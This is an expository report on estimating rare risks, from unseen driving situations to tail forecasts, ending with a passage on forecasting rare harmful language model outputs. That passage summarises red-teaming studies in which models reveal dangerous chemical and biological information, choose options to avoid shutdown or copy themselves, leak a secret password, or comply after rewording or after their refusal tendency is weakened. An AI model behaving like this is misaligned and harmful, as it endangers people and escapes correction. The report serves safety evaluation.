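The data do not support such a broad conclusion, because the 95% depends heavily on the choice of categories. If the states in the private dataset were just the 12 activities, at most 11 of them could have fewer than five recordings each. Those 11 would contain at most 44 of the 1,674 recordings, so the blind-spot mass could not exceed about 2.6%. Reaching 94.9% with the same data takes nearly 400 states. In the hospital sample, 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, and few of them could occur five times in so small a sample. The match between the two percentages is weak evidence of a general law, since finer or coarser categories would have changed the private dataset's percentage.

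The recordings also do not reflect normal use. Forward and backward falls make up 15% of the private dataset, a far larger share than in daily life. The 94.9% is therefore a share of the recordings, not of what the device would meet in service.

The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method but calculated the results by treating each state's share of the data as its probability. This gives every state that never occurred a probability of zero, so with τ = 1 the answer is always zero. The mistake matters less at τ = 5. Leaving out one observation at a time shows that the Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations whose state occurs at most τ times, while the paper counted only those whose state occurs fewer than τ times. The Good–Turing figure would therefore be 94.9% or slightly higher.

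Another problem is that the PAMAP2 recordings overlap. A new one starts every 2.5 seconds, so each shares half its data with the next. A state that occurs twice may be a single moment recorded twice, which makes f₁ too small and the estimate of the missing mass too low. Leaving out one person at a time would better test how the device will cope with new wearers, but two people are too few for that.

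### Finer categories give higher estimates

Splitting categories can never lower the Good–Turing estimate. A trip that was alone in its category is still alone after a split, and two trips that shared a category may be separated. If all trips fall in one category, the estimate is zero. If the category definition includes the exact second of departure, nearly every trip is alone in its category and the estimate approaches 100%.

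A much larger dataset shows the same effect. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied 1.6 million events in a company's purchasing records, such as creating an order or receiving an invoice, to learn how much of this work a company could safely give to an AI agent. They calculated the share of events in states with fewer than 1,000 examples, then did the same for decisions, each defined as a state together with the step that followed it.

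| State defined by | Number of states | Events in states with too few examples | Decisions with too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest activity | 42 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| The above, plus type of item and invoice rules | 190 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| The above, plus value and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Pal and Bhattacharya caution that splitting states by irrelevant details distorts the result. Categories should separate only situations that the system might handle differently. For a driverless car, wet and dry roads belong in separate categories, but Tuesdays and Wednesdays probably do not. Engineers will still disagree about many cases, so a missing mass of 0.6% means little without the rules used to sort trips into categories.

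Changes in the estimate are easier to interpret than its level. If a company keeps its categories and log size the same, and its estimate rises from 0.6% one month to 1.2% the next, the trips have probably become more varied.

### Coverage and accuracy

Pal and colleagues connect blind-spot mass to accuracy by splitting the overall figure into two parts:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered states + B × accuracy in blind-spot states

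Suppose B is 95%, and a device is right 98% of the time in well-covered states but only 60% of the time in blind-spot states. Its overall accuracy is then 0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 60% = 62%. Pal and colleagues call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling", but it applies only if the device is less accurate in blind-spot states, which may not be true. For example, software that has learned to recognise walking with the sensor tilted at 30 degrees will probably recognise it at 35. If a device with B = 95% scored 90% on a test with the same mix of states, its accuracy in the blind-spot states would have to be at least 89%.

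Requiring a minimum number of examples doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Pal and Bhattacharya simulated a simple purchasing agent that always chose the most common next step. It passed the decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 examples, if the next step was too unpredictable or if too much money was involved. They built the agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. With the limit on unpredictability at a middle setting, the agent's choices, all in states with at least 50 examples, matched what the company had done 63.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.5%. Some of the mismatches may have been acceptable alternatives.

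Blind-spot mass seems more useful for deciding what data to collect. Pal and colleagues recommend finding the states that contribute most to it, weighted by the harm an error would do. In their example with τ = 150, walking contributes nothing because its 307 recordings exceed τ. Backward falls have 122 recordings, or 7.3% of the data, and the highest weight, 1, so they contribute 0.073. Climbing stairs has an 8% share and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.048. A team following this method would record more falls first.

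The other remedy they recommend is to reduce the number of states by making the software insensitive to irrelevant differences, for example by correcting for the sensor's orientation or adjusting for walking pace. This can help, but merging states on paper lowers the blind-spot mass even if the software has not changed. A team that merges two states should therefore test that the device is equally accurate in both.

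### Whether the unanticipated can have a probability

Marron and colleagues argued that no list of conditions can be complete. The Good–Turing argument shows that the conditions nobody has thought of can still have a total probability. It requires a rule that decides whether any two trips are of the same kind, and the next trip must be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Each trip, including the next, is then equally likely to be the only one of its kind. A biologist can similarly estimate what share of the beetles in a forest belong to undiscovered species without describing any of those species.

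The argument is valid, but its first premise is stricter than it appears, because the rule must distinguish a new kind from existing ones when it occurs. If the log has no category for smoke, the estimate will omit smoke however many trips the company records. Diagnosis codes have the same weakness, since hospital staff must file a new disease under an old code until someone creates a code for it.

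People who watch the recordings can notice things the log leaves out, but they still have to decide whether a sofa and a mattress on the road are one kind of obstacle or two, and that decision changes f₁. If they decide after seeing the data, they can get almost any estimate they like, so they need to fix the rule beforehand. The rule does not have to list every kind. For example, it could treat objects on the road as the same kind if the car should respond to them in the same way, which would cover objects that nobody has thought of.

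A company can partly check exchangeability by using its first 5,000 trips to estimate what share of later trips will be of a new kind, then comparing that estimate with the actual share in the next few hundred. If the actual share is far higher, conditions are changing. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking similar estimates in software testing by varying the sampling unit. For a fleet, this could mean leaving out a whole day or city at a time instead of one trip. Neither check can detect a change that begins after the log ends.

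A situation missing from the data may still be on the designers' list. Suppose the designers had listed 45 of the 60 kinds that occurred once. The leave-one-out argument also works for the other 15 alone, as long as the designers wrote the list before the trips. The probability that the next trip involves a situation in neither the list nor the log is then about 15/10,000, or 0.15%, which is about 75 trips a day for the example fleet. Such situations are closer to what people usually mean by "unanticipated".

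### Evidence from software testing

Software testers have used these estimates more than most, in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path that an input takes through the program as a species. In one 12-hour test of an image-processing library, 63.6 million inputs followed 4,944 different paths, 447 of which occurred only once. The estimated missing mass was therefore about 7 in a million. No input had crashed the program, and any crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of a crash on the next input was at most about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

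The number of unseen kinds of situation is harder to estimate than their total probability, because thousands of extremely rare kinds may add almost nothing to that probability. Böhme's estimate of the total number of program paths was about 6,400 after 12 hours of fuzzing and 5,200 after 24. The second estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had already found 5,392 paths after a week.

In fuzzing, cases are often not exchangeable, because many fuzzers create new inputs by varying any input that reaches a new path. Ten minutes into Böhme's test, a related formula predicted that the inputs would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but they covered 83.3%. His estimates were otherwise fairly accurate. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk with this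 type of fuzzer.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one run contains many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth run enters an unexplored part of a program, bringing the number of code blocks reached only once to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.2, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block, and there are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method had about one-fifth of Good–Turing's typical error. A company should likewise count the trips that contain at least one situation seen only once, rather than the situations themselves, since one strange trip may contain several new situations.

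### Novel trips and dangerous trips

Developers of driving systems have tried related methods on databases of traffic scenarios. In a thesis, Celin used biologists' estimators to judge the completeness of one such database, StreetWise. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, sorted motorway traffic into categories and calculated how much data it would take to see every category at least once. To allow for unknown categories, they added an imaginary one and assumed a probability for it. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, for example, it takes about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing the category.

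Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen kinds, but not how many there are. The calculation for a single imaginary category gives a rough minimum. In a log of 10,000 trips, any kind with a probability above 0.03% would probably have appeared. So if the unseen kinds have a total probability of 0.6%, there are probably at least 20 or so of them, and preparing for one or two would make little difference.

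Most new kinds of trip are probably harmless. A car that meets a parade of vintage tractors for the first time may just wait for it to pass. The driving safety standard SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) therefore separates whether a scenario is known from whether it is hazardous. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard's test is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is sufficiently small. The missing mass is an upper limit on that likelihood, but it may be hundreds of times higher than the likelihood itself.

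The company could directly estimate the likelihood of a dangerous trip of a kind not yet seen by counting only the dangerous trips among the 60 that were the only ones of their kind. If two of those 60 were dangerous, the estimate would be 0.02%, or ten trips a day, though a count of two leaves a wide margin of error. If none of the 10,000 trips was dangerous, the estimate would be zero, and the upper bound from the rule of three would be 15 dangerous trips a day. The company could get the same bound without sorting its trips into kinds.

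## Estimating how often traffic exceeds a stated range

The Good–Turing method sorts situations into kinds, but many conditions vary by degree. A car ahead can brake gently or hard, and a driver changing lanes can leave a gap of 30 metres or 3. If a maker has tested its car's response to braking by the car ahead up to some limit, it needs to know how often real traffic exceeds that limit. The maker can use records of milder braking to help estimate this.

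### A number for "reasonably foreseeable"

In 2021 a UN regulation on automated lane keeping required that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It did not define "reasonably foreseeable" numerically, so a carmaker and an approval authority could disagree about which situations the car must handle. To settle such disputes, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, proposed a three-step method. Engineers first list the types of scenario in the design envelope, such as "the car ahead brakes". They then estimate the exposure, which is how many times per hour each type occurs. Finally, they look for a range of speeds, gaps or decelerations that satisfies

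scenarios per hour × probability of falling outside the range = chosen rate per hour

Everything inside the range counts as reasonably foreseeable.

The exposure step comes from *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. De Gelder and colleagues multiplied exposure by the chance of injury in each scenario to get injuries per hour. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, experts instead grade exposure from 0 to 4, which de Gelder and colleagues criticise as subjective.

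For the 2023 study, 20 experienced drivers drove a car with three radars and a camera around a fixed route of urban roads, rural roads and highways. Software labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing, then searched for combinations of labels such as "leading vehicle" and "decelerating". In 63 hours of driving, it found 1,300 occasions when the car ahead braked, or 20.6 per hour. It also found 297 cut-ins, in which another car moved into the lane ahead, and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. If the chosen rate is 0.1 per hour, the range for braking can leave out 0.1/20.6, or about 0.5%, of the braking occasions.

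### Two estimates of the tail

De Gelder and Op den Camp tried two ways of finding that range. One was kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each recorded scenario and adds the curves together. It doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, and it can handle several parameters at once. For braking, they used the initial speed of the car ahead, the fraction of that speed it lost and its average deceleration.

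The other approach, extreme value theory, used only deceleration and only the hardest 10% of brakings, those above 1.18 m/s². For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a value exceeds the threshold by more than z is then

(1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ)

where β sets the scale and γ sets how slowly the tail thins out. The best fit was γ = 0.051 and β = 0.36 m/s².

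These figures are enough to estimate, for example, how often the car ahead brakes harder than 3 m/s², which is 1.82 above the threshold:

share of the hardest 10% that exceed 3 m/s² = (1 + 0.051 × 1.82/0.36)^(−1/0.051) ≈ 0.011

rate = 20.6 × 0.10 × 0.011 ≈ 0.023 per hour

That is once in about 44 hours. The kernel estimate is about once in 10 hours.

| Limit | Kernel, 0.1 per hour | Extreme value, 0.1 per hour | Kernel, 0.01 per hour | Extreme value, 0.01 per hour |
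|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking by the car ahead (m/s²) | 3.01 | 2.34 | 5.41 | 3.36 |
| Lowest speed ratio in a cut-in | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Lowest speed ratio when approaching a slower vehicle | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

*Limits from de Gelder and Op den Camp. The speed ratio is the other vehicle's speed divided by the test car's.*

The kernel method gives the wider range every time, partly because its ranges also limit other parameters, which use up some of the permitted rate. But the disagreement between the two methods grows quickly for more extreme values. Braking harder than 5.41 m/s² happens about once in 100 hours according to the kernel estimate, and about once in 4,800 hours according to the fitted Pareto curve.

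The choice of method could decide what a carmaker is responsible for. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, when a car ahead travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² and loses 85% of its speed, an attentive driver avoids a collision more often than not, so they class the collision as preventable. With a chosen rate of 0.01 per hour, it is also reasonably foreseeable under the kernel method, and the car must avoid it, but it is not reasonably foreseeable under the extreme value method, and the rule would not apply.

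### Few data in the tail

Recorded data could settle the disagreement at 0.1 per hour, because about six of the 1,300 brakings should lie beyond the correct limit. At 0.01 per hour, the kernel limits lie beyond the most extreme recorded values, so the result depends on the shape of the bell curve, which de Gelder and Op den Camp say they chose only because it made the calculation feasible.

A theorem justifies the Pareto curve only at high thresholds, and 1.18 m/s² is gentle braking. The curve was also fitted to only about 130 brakings, so γ has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.18. At the lower end of that range, with β adjusted to match, no car would ever brake harder than about 4.4 m/s², which is plainly false. At the upper end, braking beyond 5.41 m/s² would happen about once in 260 hours. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) warns that this type of estimate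 is very sensitive to the choice of threshold and to events that are not independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), however, describes studies that used this method to predict collisions from near misses. Their predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than ordinary hypothesis tests.

A comparison with real crash rates suggests that the kernel study overestimated the danger. De Gelder and Op den Camp drew braking scenarios from the kernel distribution and simulated an attentive driver's response. The simulated driver crashed in about 0.078% of the scenarios. At 20.6 brakings an hour, that would mean a collision every 62 hours from this type of scenario alone. RAND's figures imply about one reported crash per half a million miles, which is more than 8,000 hours of driving even at 60 miles per hour. The kernel's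 wide tail, the simplified driver model or both could explain the discrepancy.

The tail alone can make a large difference to the estimated risk. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) compared the kernel method with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple bell curve to match the data, using 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German highways. The estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with the kernel method. The flow fitted the data better overall, but no better at the extremes, where the collisions occur. The researchers could not tell which estimate was closer because the true probability was unknown.

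More driving would help. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that the hours of data collected should be roughly one divided by the chosen hourly rate, so a rate of 0.01 per hour calls for 100 hours. Even that much driving would produce only one event beyond the limit on average, with a 37% chance of seeing none. A rate of one in a million hours would require a million hours of driving or extrapolating far beyond the data collected.

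### Parameters that vary together

Hard braking by the car ahead is more dangerous when the gap is short. Suppose 1% of brakings are hard and 1% happen at a short gap. If the two are independent, they occur together in 1 of 10,000 brakings, or about once every 485 hours. If half of the hard brakings happen at short gaps, perhaps because both are common in dense traffic, they occur together about once every 10 hours. Separate records of braking and gaps would look the same in both cases.

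*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of modelling such dependence, using about 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars in two braking scenarios based on the UN lane-keeping regulation. The simplest model, a Gaussian copula, describes the dependence with a single overall pattern of correlation. In one scenario, the artificial events it generated were about seven times as far from the real data as those from two more flexible models, on a standard measure of distance between distributions. In the other scenario, the differences were small. The right model therefore depends on the scenario, and engineers need joint records to choose it.

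This very large dataset does not give a rate per hour by itself, because the cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation. Calculating the rate would also require knowing how often that happened.

Even a perfect joint distribution would not determine a single range, because many ranges have the same total probability outside them. A maker could, for example, accept a lower limit on speed in return for a higher limit on braking. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that their equation usually has several solutions.

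### Models of the whole design envelope

Two methods from 2026 try to describe the whole envelope at once. In September, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposed dividing every feature of the envelope into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and giving each combination of classes a probability. There are too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand, so engineers specify how common each class is and use simple functions to describe dependencies, such as lightning often coming with storms. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Multiplying that probability by the number of situations met per hour would give the combination's exposure.

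The model is mainly for choosing test cases in realistic proportions, since the overall result depends on the mix, as in Popov's weighted sum. In the paper's example, software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with the numbers reversed. The paper also gives a formula for the number of tests needed. If the permitted failure rate is 1% and the true rate is about 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,600 randomly chosen cases, with a 5% risk of one type of error and a 20% risk of the other.

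The paper demonstrates the method by modelling automatic train operation, including weather, track, signals, road crossings and vehicles. This shows that engineers can write such a model in a manageable form, but not that its probabilities match those of a real railway. The paper suggests checking them against measured statistics.

In January, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* instead derived the range from recorded conditions. Its method centers a bell-shaped curve on each recorded point and counts a new condition as inside the range if the combined height of the curves there reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some records and decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If future conditions are exchangeable with those records, the share wrongly excluded in service will on average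 be no higher than the share they chose.

With a share of 10%, up to two of the 20.6 brakings per hour in the TNO data would fall outside the range. Reducing that to 0.01 per hour would require a share of about 0.05%, and setting that share would take at least 2,060 held-back brakings. Collecting that many would take 100 hours of driving, which matches de Gelder and Op den Camp's rule of thumb.

The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. They knew the true envelopes, so they could check the result. At the 10% setting, over 99% of the test points inside the derived envelopes were also inside the true ones. But the derived envelopes contained only 59% and 46% of the test points inside the true ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the true envelopes. A monitor based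 on the derived envelopes would raise many false alarms if aircraft began to enter those parts.

A condition inside the envelope can still be dangerous. The paper points out that its method finds where data are dense, so a dangerous condition that appears in the records will be inside. The researchers did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use.

### Conditions that are not parameters

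Suppose the car ahead slows gently, at 1 m/s², and a ladder slides off its roof. The speed, speed loss and deceleration are all within their ranges, so de Gelder and Op den Camp's method counts this as ordinary braking. Estimating the total share of unlisted conditions like the falling ladder requires a method such as Good–Turing.

Some conditions never varied in the data. The TNO drivers covered one route in daylight and good weather, so their rate of 20.6 brakings an hour may not apply at night or in snow. Rates can also change on the same road, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that traffic density, vehicles and driving behaviour will evolve over the years. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) does not need traffic frequencies because it measures how much of the space of possible scenarios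 is dangerous. This measure may help to compare two cars, but it cannot show how often either will meet danger.

### Who sets the acceptable rate

De Gelder and Op den Camp used 0.1 and 0.01 per hour only as illustrations, left the right value to future research, and suggested that large-scale use might need a much lower rate. At 0.01 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet 100 brakings beyond the limit every day. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a separate maximum rate for each level of severity but also leaves the numbers to others.

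Regulators have mostly put the burden of proving safety on manufacturers. Under the UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A manufacturer that uses de Gelder and Op den Camp's method would therefore have to justify its chosen rate by comparison with human driving. The comparison also needs suitable data. Commenting on the draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council objected to basing targets for automated valet parking on decades-old national accident figures and asked for recent data from the same area and type of service.

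Using a human benchmark to set how often traffic may exceed one limit requires estimating how likely harm is when it does. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, collision and injury. For example, if one in 1,000 brakings beyond the limit would kill someone, matching the human rate of about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours would allow one braking beyond the limit about every 3,700 hours. That rate leaves no allowance for deaths in other types of scenario. If 20 types shared the allowance equally, each could exceed its limit only once in about 74,000 hours.

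An authority would also need to set the rate for the whole envelope. De Gelder and Op den Camp apply the rate to each type of scenario separately, so a manufacturer that split "the car ahead brakes" into separate types for wet and dry roads could double the number of brakings it was allowed to leave out.

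## Forecasting rare language model outputs from test results

The tail methods used for traffic need a quantity that varies by degree, such as how hard a car brakes. A safety test of a language model usually records only whether the model gave an unwanted answer to each query. If none of 1,000 test queries produces one, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from the same test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They then extrapolated from the queries that came closest, much as de Gelder and Op den Camp extrapolated from hard braking. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested.

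### Elicitation probability

A language model generates each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, so it can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, that request has an elicitation probability of about 0.01%, and a test that sends it only once will almost certainly record a pass.

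Many queries that look safe in a test can still produce a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to each of five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

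Jones and colleagues mostly used a measure that requires less computation than repeated sampling. They wrote a sentence containing the forbidden information and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes only one pass through the model, which gives the probability of each token in the sentence. The result is lower than the true elicitation probability because the model could reveal the same information in other words.

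### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method first converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and can take any value, so every extrapolated score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, which gave the Pareto curve for braking, then supplies the shape of the tail. It allows three types, depending on whether γ in the Pareto formula is positive, negative or zero. Jones and colleagues assumed that γ is zero, which is the Gumbel type. The share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), then falls by the same factor with each equal increase in ψ, and its logarithm follows a straight line:

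log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To find a and b, the method ranks the test scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, it treats the highest score as the level that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest as the level for 2 in 1,000, and so on down to the tenth, at 1 in 100. It fits a line to these ten points by least squares and ignores the other 990, since ordinary queries may be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which S equals 1/n:

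ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose −log p is 20 for the worst of 100 queries and 14 for the worst of 1,000. If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 14/20 = 0.7.

| Number of queries | −log p of the worst query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.00008% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% |

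*An invented example. Only the first two rows come from the test.*

The worst test query had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted answer, but the worst of a million queries would produce one about once in 120 tries. If users asked each of the million queries once, the chance of at least one unwanted answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, would be about 6%, because many other queries would be nearly as risky as the worst.

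### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models would reveal how to make or handle ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the information. The researchers used the results from 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

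They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. This time they varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user arrives, to see whether any of 100,000 system prompts would make the model choose the bad option.

For comparison, they made the same forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

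| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the forbidden sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to elicit a key word from it | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one forbidden sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing the bad option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to the bad option | 1.0 | 4.1 |

*Average errors in orders of magnitude, from Jones and colleagues. An error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.*

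The Gumbel-tail method did better on every measure, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error to 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, with 1,000 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

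In the multiple-choice tests, the model often had a high probability of choosing the bad option during the test itself, which left little to forecast. When no system prompt in the test raised that probability above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, which comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know. The researchers collected at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47.

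None of these forecasts covered a deployment more than 900 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for much larger deployments, because a billion queries are only a little further along the line on a logarithmic plot. However, any error in the line's slope makes the forecast less accurate with each tenfold increase in queries.

### What ten points can establish

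The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover only one tenfold step, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for a million queries extends the line by three more tenfold steps. Even if the tail is straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the worked example, the forecast would be 3.5% instead of 0.8% if the scores rose a third faster, and 0.1% if they rose a third more slowly.

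The tail may also bend beyond the test data. If γ were 0.1 there instead of zero, the example's forecast would be about 5%. Jones and colleagues justify choosing zero by an analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot with more training, and looking for the worst of n queries is a little like training for n steps. The analogy makes the Gumbel type plausible, but the better evidence is that the forecasts worked fairly well.

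The forecasts worked less well on queries from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, the forecast extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and was too low by a factor of about 60.

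Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Random variation in the top scores usually makes forecasts too high, while a bend in the tail can push them either way. Forecasts are too low when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. Missing kinds probably mattered less for Jones and colleagues, because one model following one set of instructions wrote the queries for each substance, whereas real users vary their queries more. The Good–Turing formula could estimate how common the missing kinds are, but not how dangerous.

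### When the users change

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they note that attackers may adjust their queries to the model and that people may put it to new uses.

Some changes are easy to allow for. Suppose the riskiest kinds of query in the worked example become three times as common. A million new queries then contain as many of them as three million old ones, and the forecast for the worst query rises from 0.8% to 1.7%.

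A new kind of query is much harder to deal with. Suppose someone publishes a trick that gets an unwanted answer 20% of the time, and one query in 10,000 then uses it. A million queries would include about 100 uses of the trick and produce about 20 unwanted answers, although the old forecast gave only a 6% chance of even one. A fresh test of 1,000 queries probably wouldn't reveal the change, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would use the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of users can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries, if the deployment is large enough.

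Another experiment tested forecasts when the users changed between testing and deployment. Researchers gave a small model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

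Users can move a query into the high-risk tail with ordinary rewording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Given 100 attempts at each request in a sample, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. Testing a request in only one wording can therefore badly underestimate its risk.

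Test queries taken from real past conversations would come closer to meeting the assumption, at least until users changed again. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and treating the highest one so far as a warning. That could work for the published trick, because it fails four times out of five and a developer might notice it before it succeeded. But monitoring can detect a new trick only after someone has used it.

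Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the scores of their riskiest queries followed the line fitted to a small test. This divided the squared error by about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version divided it by 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The method worked about as well when test and deployment prompts differed, but training required examples of the deployment prompts. They warn that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

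### Estimating very small probabilities

Even if the users stay the same, the forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities. Estimating them by counting is slow, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears on average once in 100,000 attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this rarity also leaves few examples for training a model to find such answers.

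Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which makes rare answers more common and then corrects for the change. They altered a model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, collected answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The match is hard to confirm for the rarest outputs, because the ordinary samples had 10,000 answers per query, and an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about once.

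They also used their estimates to accurately predict the worst case among unseen queries. The test was fairly easy, however, because they split 7,725 reworded requests at random (30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment), which usually put different wordings of the same request in both sets.

A second approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. Their algorithm groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity or by how harmful the answers already are. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. Copies split the original's weight, so each group's total weight stays the same and the final estimate is correct on average.

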